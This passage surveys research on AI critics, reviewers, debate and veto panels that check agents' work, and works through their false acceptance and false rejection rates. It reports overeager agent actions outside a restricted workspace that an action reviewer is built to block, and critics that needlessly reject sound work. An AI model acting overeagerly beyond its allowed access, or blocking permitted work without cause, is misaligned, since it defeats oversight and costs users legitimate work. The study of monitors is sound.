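Jiang and colleagues' own tests of ACCORD support this interpretation. With GPT-5-mini, ACCORD raised completion of the challenge tasks from 42.0% to 62.6%. But telling the agent to explore the apps and inspect their contents raised it to 60.4%, so the separate reviewer added only 2.2 percentage points. On the easier tasks, the reviewer added 6 points.

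Jiang and colleagues also tried Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own proposed action without new evidence. Completion fell from 63.7% to 60.1% on the easier tasks and from 42.0% to 40.1% on the challenge tasks. The model often made false assumptions about the apps and confidently rejected actions because of them.

BLACKSWAN's critic looked further than ACCORD's. In tasks that ended in failure, it made 0.91 new queries per check, compared with 0.26 for ACCORD. The reviewer never queried the app where the error occurred in 53% of ACCORD's failures and 11% of BLACKSWAN's. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to the burden of proof, since a reviewer that approves by default has little reason to keep looking. The refuting question may help mainly by leading the critic to check apps it would otherwise have ignored.

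### What task success cannot show

These completion rates don't measure a critic's false acceptance rate or false rejection rate. A blocked agent gets another try, which can hide the critic's mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 80 are sound. One critic blocks 15 of the 20 faulty actions and none of the sound ones. Another blocks the same 15 faulty actions and 40 sound ones. If the agent proposes each blocked sound action again and the critic then allows it, the agent will be equally successful with either critic. But the first critic's false rejection rate is 0% and the second's is 50%. If rejected work went to a human instead, the second critic would cause 40 needless reviews.

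BLACKSWAN limits the damage from such mistakes. The agent can redraft a blocked action up to three times in a row, and the last draft runs even if the critic still rejects it. This prevents repeated rejections from stopping the task, but it also means that a rejection isn't final, whereas it would be at a delivery gate.

Completion rates depend on more than how often the critic accepts faulty actions. An agent can also fail because it never proposes a necessary action, which was the most common error with every method. BLACKSWAN left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. The critic may also correctly reject a faulty action, and the agent may then replace it with another faulty one.

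Oh and colleagues report that BLACKSWAN rejected the agent's attempt to end the task in 20.7% of tasks that failed and 2.9% of tasks that succeeded. For ACCORD, the figures were 1.8% and 4.1%. BLACKSWAN's rejections were clearly more informative, but the outcomes were measured after the agent had responded to the critic, so the figures don't show a false acceptance rate of 79.3% and a false rejection rate of 2.9%. If the critic rightly objects that something is missing and the agent then fixes it, the task counts as a success and the objection looks like a false rejection.

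Across all its checks, BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4% of actions, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. The unchecked agent completed 58.4% of tasks, and most of these required it to get every change right, so it seems unlikely that more than half of its proposed actions were faulty. Some of BLACKSWAN's rejections were probably unnecessary, although repeated rejections of the same step also raise the figure. In the alarm example, the agent first proposed to delete one alarm, and the critic correctly objected that the user wanted it disabled. But the critic also upheld a questionable objection that the action did not deal with a second alarm, which the agent could have handled in its next step.

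A cleaner test would have critics give one verdict on finished work whose correctness is already known, as Kaddour and colleagues did with bug-finding prompts on SWE-bench Pro. Without such a test, the AppWorld results support refutation as part of checking and revision, but they don't show that a refuting critic gives better verdicts.

### What OpenAI reports about its reviewers

OpenAI has deliberately made its code reviewer less likely to object. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers will ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want the reviewer to post a comment only when the expected benefit outweighs the time spent checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. For example, if a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20,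 a comment is worth posting only if it is more than 37.5% likely to be correct.

Telling the reviewer to share as many findings as possible made it catch more real bugs but raise more false alarms. Telling it to report only the most critical and certain problems had the opposite effect. The reviewer improved on both counts when it had access to the whole codebase and could run code. Trębacz and colleagues prefer more sensitive checks when training a model to write code, where false alarms matter less than missed errors.

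The reviewer commented on 36% of code changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. These figures suggest that many comments were useful, but they don't measure the reviewer's error rate, because an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. They also don't count the bugs that the reviewer missed.

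OpenAI's figures for a different reviewer, which decides whether Codex may take actions outside its restricted workspace, come closer to giving the two error rates. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, measured against users' own approvals, and blocked 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour. The two samples are too different to combine the results into one measure of how well the reviewer distinguishes acceptable actions from overeager ones.

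## The case for assigning a critic to argue the opposing side

In BLACKSWAN, the same model proposes an action, lists the ways it could be wrong and judges each of them. Another remedy gives the last two jobs to separate models. An *assigned opponent* argues against the work, and a judge decides after considering both sides. This lets the judge stay neutral, whereas a skeptical judge has to look for faults and weigh them fairly at the same time.

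An agent's report presents the work from the agent's side, and without an assigned critic, nobody presents the other side to the judge. A critic can point to evidence the judge would have missed. This helps only if the judge can tell a good objection from a bad one.

### Devil's advocates in human groups

Management researchers tested assigned critics on people long before language models existed. Their usual baseline was the "expert approach", in which managers base a strategic decision on analyses and proposals from staff experts. Participants in the devil's advocate condition also received a critique of the proposal, while those in the dialectical inquiry condition received a rival proposal built on opposite assumptions. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, for example, participants studied a case about a company, received one of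 these treatments in writing or on videotape, and proposed their own strategies.

The early experiments gave conflicting results. In 1990, Charles Schwenk pooled them statistically in a meta-analysis and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert approach alone.

Later work also supports assigning a critic. Roberto (2012) describes an experiment he ran with two colleagues, in which groups had to pool what each member knew to solve a mystery. Groups did much better when one member was told to question assumptions and probe the others' thinking. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed techniques for intelligence analysts using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy. The review also suggests that weighing evidence matters more than seeking evidence against one's own view,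 and a small experiment with 21 students supported this. If the same holds for language models, how well the judge weighs evidence may matter more than how hard the critic argues.

A devil's advocate may still be worse than someone who really disagrees. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that the first privately held the assigned position, knew that the second held a different one, and did not know what the third thought. The sincere minority did better than all three on the quantity and quality of solutions people produced.

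Better arguments don't fully explain the difference between sincere dissenters and devil's advocates. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on compensation in a legal case, in which each participant read arguments that the researchers had written in advance but attributed to other participants. The dissenter made the same arguments in both conditions, but in one believed them and in the other was playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted how many were the participants' own and how many repeated what others had said. According to Nemeth and colleagues, an earlier comparison of this kind found that a devil's advocate mostly led people to reinforce the view they already held.

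Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar difference in how groups look for information. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three, some of which agreed from the start and some of which really disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate technique. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement prevented this more effectively than the technique did. One explanation, from an interview in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can properly argue with a person who is only pretending.

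These studies support assigning an opponent when the alternative is no opposition. They mostly measured a group's ideas, decisions or searches rather than its verdicts on finished work, so they don't give error rates for such verdicts. It is also unclear whether an opponent's sincerity affects a judge that is a language model. A developer could hide from the judge that the opponent was told to object, but the judge would then lose a good reason to discount the opponent's weaker objections. The closest equivalent to a sincere dissenter is another model that rejects the work without being told to, and veto rules use such models.

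### Debate before a weaker judge

Khan and colleagues ran one of the best-known tests of assigned opposition between language models in their 2024 paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had two copies of a strong model argue for different answers to a question about a story. The judge, either a person or a weaker model, could not read the story but could see short quotations from it that a program had verified. With debate, model judges were 76% accurate and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% with no help.

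The researchers also found that debate worked better than a single adviser arguing unopposed for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, and debate beat the single adviser on every kind of task. But compared with a judge who answered the question alone, debate helped reliably only on reading tasks where the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed.

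If a judge sees only an agent's final report, an opponent with access to the files can show it facts it could not have learned from the report. If the judge sees the whole log, the opponent can still help by finding the one line that matters among thousands, but the 2024 results give less reason to expect a gain.

Many later systems use a looser kind of debate, in which several copies of a model discuss a question without assigned sides. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) cites research finding that such debates are sensitive to prompt wording and may do no better than cheaper methods. Adding agents can reduce performance on complex coding tasks. MARS, a 2025 alternative, replaces the discussion with independent reports from three reviewers. A fourth model weighs their evidence and decides.

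*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) tested models on real criminal cases and used one of these looser debates as a comparison. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, debate cut the share of innocent defendants convicted from 84% to 43% and the share of guilty ones acquitted from 10% to 5%. With Llama 3.1 8B, it cut wrongful convictions from 37% to 8%, but wrongful acquittals rose from 45% to 71%. An assigned role is supposed to determine which way the discussion pushes the judge. Nothing did so here, because the debaters all had the same prompt and differed only through random variation in their outputs.

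### Adversarial Review

In Adversarial Review, a main agent writes code or a plan, a *reviewer* looks for faults in it, and a *critic* checks whether each reported fault is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The critic is allowed to agree with the review. The method has no neutral judge.

The turns run as follows.

1. The main agent produces a version of the work, which nobody may edit while the review is under way.
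2. The reviewer writes a review and ends it with either approval or a request for changes.
3. A fresh critic reads the work and the review, and agrees or disagrees.
4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds with a revised review, which goes back to the critic. They continue until they agree or reach a limit of five rounds.
5. The main agent revises the work in light of the agreed review, and the process starts again on the new version.

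The process stops early only if the reviewer finds no faults on the first attempt and the critic immediately agrees. Any disagreement leads to another version, even if they eventually conclude that the work was sound. This rule guards against accepting work too soon, but it also exposes correct work to further edits. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Qiu and Gill allowed at most two such cycles for the plan and two for the code.

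The first test used 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role.

| Method | Agents | Problems solved | Hard problems solved, of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Agent criticises its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

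Adding a critic improved results where one or two ordinary reviewers made no difference, but the table doesn't show whether the gain came from the critic or from more attempts. The agent with one reviewer revised its code only once, whereas Adversarial Review could send it back repeatedly. MARS also allowed repeated revision, and Adversarial Review's lead over it is only about five problems, which could plausibly be due to chance.

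Adversarial Review solved 75.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for the unreviewed agent. Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the unreviewed agent. It also reviewed the agent's plan before coding began, which may have contributed to the gain.

In one task involving the plotting library matplotlib, a reset operation erased settings that hid the labels on some axes. The unreviewed agent and the MARS agent both tried to restore the settings after the reset and failed the hidden tests. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer made the same mistake, but the critic caught it and the agent removed the faulty reset instead. Its patch was less than half the length of the others and was the only one to pass.

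Those results measure the finished code. Qiu and Gill also tested the reviews themselves on SWE-PRBench, which has 100 real proposed code changes and the comments human reviewers made on them. A language model checked whether each automated comment matched a human one. The score, F1, combines the share of human comments the method found with the share of its comments that matched.

On this test, the original Adversarial Review did worst, with an F1 of 0.457 against 0.495 for a single reviewer. Qiu and Gill traced this to *false consensus*, in which the two models agree without enough evidence. In one case, the reviewer reported one real bug and a few tentative concerns. The critic endorsed them all and added another speculative concern, and three of the five resulting comments counted as fabricated. In another case, the critic found a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without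 citing any code, and the critic gave in.

The remedy was to let the critic disagree only when it can cite code that contradicts the review. Otherwise, it must say either that it agrees or that it has a concern it can't yet support. If it raises such a concern, the reviewer must cite code that either confirms the reported bug or rules it out. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested.

That gain may be partly due to fitting the prompts to the test, since Qiu and Gill used the same 100 code changes to find the problem and to measure the improvement. F1 also doesn't show whether the revised method found more faults, raised fewer false alarms, or both. Some unmatched comments may identify real faults that the human reviewers missed. The SWE-bench Verified test did not use the revised wording, so its effect on finished code is unknown.

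### A defence lawyer for a judge that leans towards guilt

Code critics usually argue that something is wrong. In OBJECTION, Jeong and Lee assigned a model to argue the reverse, as a defence lawyer in criminal cases. Models that predict verdicts usually take the facts from written judgments, which tend to follow the prosecution's account, so they convict too readily. A guilty verdict is a finding of fault, so convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to a false rejection and acquitting a guilty one to a false acceptance.

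One language model plays both judge and defence lawyer, with different instructions for each role. The judge decides in three stages whether the act meets the definition of the crime, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant can be held responsible. At each stage, the judge makes a provisional ruling, the lawyer argues against it using evidence from the case, and the judge rules again. The case ends in acquittal if the judge rules for the defendant at any stage.

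One of the cases concerns a man whose guest returned after a gambling dispute and stabbed him. The man pinned the attacker down with a knee on the neck for about ten minutes until the police came, and the attacker died. The judge first ruled that the force was excessive because the knife was gone. The lawyer pointed out that the attacker was still struggling and threatening to kill, and that the defendant had called the police twice and asked them to hurry. The judge then accepted the claim of self-defence. The lawyer had only drawn attention to facts of the case that the judge had neglected in the first ruling.

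In the main result, OBJECTION had a wrongful conviction rate of 16.7% on 3,412 real South Korean cases, compared with 82.9% for a different system, LJPIV. LJPIV had learned from artificial examples of innocence, and it also acquitted half of the guilty defendants. To find out what the lawyer itself contributes, Jeong and Lee removed or replaced parts of OBJECTION on two other sets of cases, ELAM and CAIL, in which the innocent cases are artificial. Every version used Qwen 2.5 7B.

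| Version | ELAM: innocent convicted | ELAM: guilty acquitted | CAIL: innocent convicted | CAIL: guilty acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the lawyer | 38.8% | 2.0% | 27.9% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary critic instead of the lawyer | 56.4% | 2.0% | 55.7% | 5.7% |
| With the lawyer | 23.2% | 21.6% | 10.7% | 33.9% |

With an ordinary critic, which only checked whether the reasoning was sound, the judge still convicted more than half of the innocent defendants. Adding a critic therefore isn't enough, because its assigned role also matters.

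On ELAM, the lawyer corrected the judge's lean toward conviction but did not make the judge more accurate. Wrongful convictions fell by about 16 percentage points, wrongful acquittals rose by about 20, and d′ fell from about 2.3 to 1.5, though the 2.3 is uncertain because one of the error rates behind it is so low. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight rather than an aid to reasoning. On CAIL, both error rates fell and d′ rose from about 0.9 to 1.7, so there the lawyer does seem to have helped the judge tell the two kinds of case apart.

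Developers can also adjust how strongly the critic argues. Making the lawyer milder raised wrongful convictions from 10.7% to 31.1% on CAIL and from 16.7% to 58.8% on the real cases, but it also caught more of the guilty on CAIL. Jeong and Lee prefer the stronger version because they consider a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal. A bank checking an agent's payments might reasonably prefer the milder one.

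OBJECTION and the code critics suggest that an assigned role can push a judge in either direction, so developers should measure which way the judge tends to err before choosing the role. In Cuadron and Gupta's test of code reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted almost 95% of wrong implementations, so it would need a critic to argue against the code. GPT-6 Astra rejected 58% of correct implementations, which such a critic would probably make worse, so it would need a defender to argue that the code was right. But GPT-6 Astra could barely tell correct code from wrong code, so a defender that brought no new evidence would just replace false rejections with false acceptances.

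Developers can't entirely predict which way a critic will shift a judge's verdicts. On the real cases, Llama 3.1 8B already leaned slightly towards acquittal before Jeong and Lee added the lawyer. With the full OBJECTION method, it convicted 46% of innocent defendants, up from 37%, and acquitted 19% of guilty ones, down from 45%. A developer who relied on the role's name alone would have expected more acquittals. The method also changes the order and separation of the stages, which may explain the result.

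### When the opponent has no good argument

An assigned opponent must object even when the work is sound and it has no true objection to make. Suppose half of an agent's work has failed, and a critic that is free to stay silent objects to 80% of the failed work and 20% of the sound work. An objection from this critic raises the chance that the work has failed from 50% to 80%. If the critic must object every time, the chance stays at 50%, because the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected. The judge can then learn only from the content of the objection, and has to be good enough to evaluate it.

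OBJECTION reduces this problem by letting the lawyer answer "No Objection" when there are no grounds to challenge the provisional ruling. It also tells the judge to adopt only arguments that agree with the facts of the case. In a blind comparison of 50 cases, police investigators rated the lawyer's arguments 4.86 out of 5 for staying within the given facts. But an argument can be faithful to the facts and still support the wrong verdict. On the real cases, the judge using Qwen 2.5 7B acquitted 404 of the 1,291 guilty defendants. In assault cases, it often gave too much weight to claims of self-defence when both people had been fighting, and in fraud cases it accepted unsupported denials of intent.

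Persuasion doesn't explain all of these errors. The judge made 370 of them at the first stage. In roughly 68% of those, it concluded in its reasoning that the act met the definition of the crime, then gave the opposite answer. Jeong and Lee attribute this to inconsistency in the underlying model. A more capable judge might avoid such slips without being any better at resisting a weak argument.

How much the lawyer's argument sways the judge also depends on what else the judge is given. OBJECTION first extracts a short list of facts from each case: who acted, against whom, what they did and what they intended. When Jeong and Lee removed this list, wrongful acquittals rose from 21.6% to 62.4% on ELAM, but only from 33.9% to 42.1% on CAIL. When they removed the three separate stages, the lawyer's argument dominated the judgement, and wrongful acquittals rose to 68% on ELAM and 72% on CAIL.

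The most extreme failure came from adding the lawyer to LJPIV, the system trained on artificial innocence. On ELAM, LJPIV alone had convicted 47.6% of innocent defendants and acquitted only 2.4% of guilty ones, so a defence lawyer seemed the right role to offset its lean towards conviction. With the lawyer, it acquitted 99.6% of the guilty. LJPIV had already been trained to detect signs of innocence, and it seems to have treated every defence as one. Choosing a role that opposes the judge's lean is therefore not enough if the judge can't discount a weak argument.

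Weak objections can also damage good code. In a SWE-bench Verified task from the astronomy library astropy, an agent had to add one option to a routine that writes tables. Without review, it made a 24-line change that passed the hidden tests. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading routine separately. The critic should have defended the plan by dismissing the question as irrelevant to the task. It didn't, so the agent added code to deal with the question, and the larger patch failed.

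Qiu and Gill's later requirement that both sides cite code makes empty objections harder to sustain, but the astropy question might still have met it, because the reading routine exists and can be cited. A citation shows that an objection refers to something real, but not that the fault would occur or that the task required anyone to prevent it. A stricter method, called Refute-or-Promote, tests an objection before counting it.

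## The case for letting a minority of judges veto

An assigned opponent objects because a developer has told it to, so the fact that it objects is not very informative. An objection is more informative when it comes from a model that was free to accept the work, and veto rules make use of this. Several judges assess the same work separately, and the panel rejects it if a set minority, or even a single judge, votes to reject.

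The main argument for such a rule is that many judges overlook faults far more often than they invent them. Jain and colleagues found that their judges of student feedback accepted about 75% of failed work and rejected about 4% of correct work. A judge with these rates rejects failed work about six times as often as correct work, so its rejection is strong evidence of a fault. Its acceptance is weak evidence of correctness, because it accepts most work of either kind. Majority voting gives both votes equal weight, so several acceptances can override a rejection even though the rejection is stronger evidence.

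### The arithmetic of voting

Let f be one judge's false acceptance rate and r its false rejection rate, and suppose that n such judges make their mistakes independently. Under a single-veto rule, work of either kind gets through only if every judge accepts it. The panel's error rates are therefore:

false acceptance rate = fⁿ

false rejection rate = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If the panel needs v votes to reject, the chance that it rejects a piece of work is the sum, for every k from v to n, of

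C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here q is the chance that one judge rejects the work. It equals 1 − f for failed work and r for correct work. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. The table gives results for five judges with f = 0.75 and r = 0.04.

| Rule | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 75% | 4% |
| Five judges, one vote rejects | 24% | 18% |
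| Five judges, two votes reject | 63% | 1.5% |
| Five judges, three votes reject (majority) | 90% | 0.06% |

Majority voting makes over-acceptance worse here. Each judge is more likely than not to accept failed work, so adding judges makes a wrong majority more likely. With fifteen judges, the false acceptance rate would be 98%. The usual argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which holds that a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time. These judges meet that condition for correct work but not for failed work. Whenever f is above one half, a majority vote amplifies the judges' tendency to accept failed work, whether it comes from deference or something else.

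The same thing can happen when one model votes repeatedly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B check coding agents' work against each criterion nine times. On about a fifth of the criteria, the model was wrong in most of the nine runs. For these criteria, a single answer was right 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5% and a majority of seven 2.4%. This decline follows from how the study sorted the criteria, so it adds little to the formula. The size of the group is more useful to know, because it is large enough for extra votes to eventually lower the overall score.

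Every five-judge rule in the table separates correct from failed work better than one judge does, with a d′ between 1.6 and 2.0 compared with about 1.1. The gain comes from having five independent opinions. The number of votes needed to reject mainly sets how strict the panel is, so a developer who finds the single veto too strict can require two votes to reject.

### Fourteen judges of student feedback

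Jain and colleagues tested veto rules on their fourteen judges. A simple majority caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

This improves on majority voting, but by much less than the formula predicts. Fourteen independent judges who each accepted 75% of the invalid items and rejected 4% of the valid ones would, under the same rule, catch 48% of the invalid items and reject only 0.2% of the valid ones, for a d′ of about 2.8. The real panel's d′ was about 1.2, hardly better than that of one such judge. The shortfall is partly because most of the real judges accepted more than 75% of the invalid items. The rest probably comes from judges making the same mistakes.

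The judges often missed the same invalid items. If the fourteen judges had missed faults independently, about 2% of the invalid items would have got past all of them. In fact, 26% did (a chart caption in the same paper gives 29%). Even a rule that let any single judge veto would have accepted these items.

The formula comes much closer to predicting how many valid items a single veto would wrongly reject. It gives 44%, and the actual figure would have been at most 42%, since all fourteen judges correctly accepted 58% of the valid items. The figure may be lower, because an item also drops out of the 58% if a judge returned no usable label. These judges' missed errors seem to have overlapped more than their false alarms, which is the worst combination for a veto rule.

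Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four after comparing different thresholds against the human labels, so the result probably makes the rule look slightly better than it is. A developer with a different panel or task would also need labelled examples to choose a threshold. The developer could instead use those labels to estimate each judge's bias and correct for it by regression, which Jain and colleagues found more accurate than any vote.

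They also chose the threshold to estimate what share of a model's feedback was valid, not to decide whether to accept each item. Four votes gave the smallest maximum error, 2.8 percentage points. False acceptances and false rejections offset each other in such an estimate. If 925 of 1,000 items were valid, the four-vote panel would wrongly accept about 52 items and wrongly reject about 42. The resulting estimate would be 93.5% valid, only one point too high, despite 94 errors on individual items. Someone using the panel to accept or reject individual items might reasonably prefer another threshold.

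### What to do with a missing vote

Judges sometimes fail to return a usable verdict. In the student-feedback study, 9.7% of the judgements were missing at first, often because a judge did not reproduce the feedback or its line number in the required format. The voting rule must specify how to count missing votes, and that choice can change the outcome.

"Reject if four judges object" and "accept if eleven judges approve" are the same rule when all fourteen judges vote. But if ten approve, two object and two return nothing usable, the first rule accepts the work and the second rejects it, because the second treats missing votes like objections. The majority rule in the study did the same, since it required eight approvals. After Jain and colleagues repaired many of the labels, missing votes fell to 3.5% and the majority rule's maximum error fell from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points. The four-vote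 veto's maximum error barely changed, because the veto counted only explicit objections.

Missing votes become a bigger problem as the panel grows. If each of fourteen judges randomly failed to answer 9.7% of the time, about three quarters of all items would lack at least one vote, and a rule requiring unanimous approval would reject them all. Counting only explicit objections avoids this, but it treats a judge that crashed as one that approved. For an irreversible action, such as a payment, asking the judge again would be safer.

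### Effective votes

The formula fails mainly because it assumes that judges make mistakes independently. Suppose that 60% of failed work has a fault that no judge on the panel can detect, and that each judge independently misses 37.5% of the remaining faults. A single judge still has a false acceptance rate of 75%. But letting any one of five judges veto lowers that rate only to about 60%, instead of 24%, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 60%. If the judges' false alarms remain independent, the panel still rejects 18% of correct work.

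Researchers measure the overlap by counting a panel's *effective votes*, meaning the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of statistical information. The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The panel has n effective votes if the judges' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and only one if they always err on the same items (ρ = 1).

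Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer most often given by 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine had 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

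Choosing judges from different companies did little to help, because two models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than two from different ones. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. Kohli tested judges on classification and on choosing between two responses, so the figure for judges of agents' work could be higher or lower.

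Repeated votes from the same model can add almost no information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two responses in LLMBar, a benchmark with deliberately misleading examples. Errors in repeated answers from the same Qwen3 model had correlations between 0.944 and 0.972. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. For MiniMax models, the correlations were between 0.664 and 0.706, so five votes were still equivalent to fewer than 1.4 independent votes.

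More accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of judges on 400 pairs of responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three had 1.41 effective votes. A panel of ten judges built from five small open models had 3.75 effective votes on the same pairs, though its members averaged 63% accuracy.

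The number of effective votes is a rough guide to what a veto can do. Hossain and colleagues point out that it summarises lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. It also combines missed faults with false alarms, which affect a veto differently. A veto catches more faults when judges miss different ones, but it wrongly rejects more good work when they raise different false alarms, so a developer should measure the overlap in each kind of error separately.

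In a small analysis, *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested three judges on claims for which the right answer was "conflicting" because the evidence conflicted. The majority wrongly declared the claim true or false in 27 cases. All three judges made this mistake in 14 of them, so no veto could have corrected it. In the other 13, two judges outvoted one that had declined to take a side. A rule that let this judge veto the majority would have prevented nearly half of the mistakes, although it would presumably also have produced some false findings of conflict.

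### The strictest judge on the panel

Real judges also differ in how readily they accept work. Under a single-veto rule, the panel is at least as strict as its strictest member, because more lenient judges can't override a veto. Suppose four judges have the usual false acceptance rate of 75% and false rejection rate of 4%, and the fifth is the stricter Gemini 2.5 Pro, with rates of 46.5% and 16.2%. If their errors were independent, replacing an ordinary judge with Gemini would cut the panel's false acceptance rate from 24% to 15% and raise its false rejection rate from 18% to 29%.

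A judge's overall accuracy doesn't measure how strict it is. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. The models averaged 96.5% accuracy, but the share of their errors that were false acceptances differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. A longer, more detailed prompt lowered this share by 29 points. A panel chosen for accuracy alone could therefore be much stricter or more lenient than its developer intended.

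A veto rule complicates the search for independent judges. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, which raised the number of effective independent votes from 1.88 to 3.83. The small models made different mistakes partly because they made many more, averaging 66% accuracy. The stronger judges can outvote these mistakes under majority voting, but if a single judge could veto, each unfounded objection would be final.

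A veto is also unsuitable for judges that already reject too much, such as GPT-6 Astra in Cuadron and Gupta's test of code reviewers. If five independent judges had Astra's error rates and any one of them could veto, they would accept only about 1% of code, whether it was correct or wrong.

A minority's objections are also less reliable on some tasks than on others. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge 3,241 short programs without running them. When the panel split four to three, the minority was right only 38% of the time. That figure includes minorities that voted to approve, which would not have used a veto. But Shu describes the panel as skewed towards false rejection, so it is poorly suited to a veto rule, which would lead to more rejections.

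One of the programs counted the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. For numbers of two or more digits, it used the correct formula, 18 × 10ⁿ⁻². Four of the seven judges rejected it, and one of them gave its own mistaken derivation. If one veto were enough to reject a program, that mistake would have led to its rejection even if the other six judges had accepted it.

### Pessimistic verification of proofs

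The best evidence for a single veto comes from mathematics. A proof fails if any essential step is wrong, so one real error is enough to reject it, however many reviewers overlooked it. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) check a proof several times with the same model and reject it as soon as one check reports a serious error. The pessimism comes from this way of combining verdicts, since each reviewer gets neutral instructions that say to accept a proof with only small, easily repaired slips.

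Huang and colleagues tested three ways of dividing up the checking:

- **Simple.** Several reviewers read the whole proof in parallel, all with the same instructions.
- **Vertical.** The method cuts the proof into short pieces of a few lines. Each reviewer sees the whole proof but checks only one piece.
- **Progressive.** A reviewer first checks the whole proof. If it finds no error, the method divides the proof in half and has each half checked, then divides the halves again. It stops when it finds an error or reaches a set limit.

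The progressive method catches obvious errors with little computation and saves close reading for proofs that pass the first check. With three levels, it makes at most seven checks: one of the whole proof, two of the halves and four of the quarters.

The simple version uses repeated votes from one model, the arrangement that did so little on LLMBar. It works better here, probably because finding an error in a long proof depends partly on chance. Suppose each review has a 20% chance of catching a particular error. Across twelve independent reviews, at least one will catch it 93% of the time, but a majority will catch it less than 1% of the time. Huang and colleagues likewise found that adding reviews barely changed the results under majority voting but kept improving them under a single veto.

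In the main comparison, GPT-5-mini checked 300 proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof counted as correct only if human graders had given it full marks.

| Method | Faulty proofs caught | Correct proofs accepted | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 67.5% | 92.3% | 32.5% | 7.7% |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 84.2% | 85.7% | 15.8% | 14.3% |

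The 67.5% is calculated from the paper's balanced F1 of 0.780, which is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty proofs caught and the share of correct proofs accepted. The same calculation on the full set of 1,000 proofs gives 66.1%, so the smaller set seems representative. On those 1,000 proofs, the progressive method caught 81.6% of the faulty ones and accepted 85.0% of the correct ones.

False acceptances fell by half, while false rejections nearly doubled. On the 300 proofs, d′ rose from about 1.9 to 2.1, so most of the change seems to come from a stricter threshold, though discrimination also improved slightly. Judged by these labels, the progressive method is better only if avoiding false acceptances matters enough to justify the extra false rejections.

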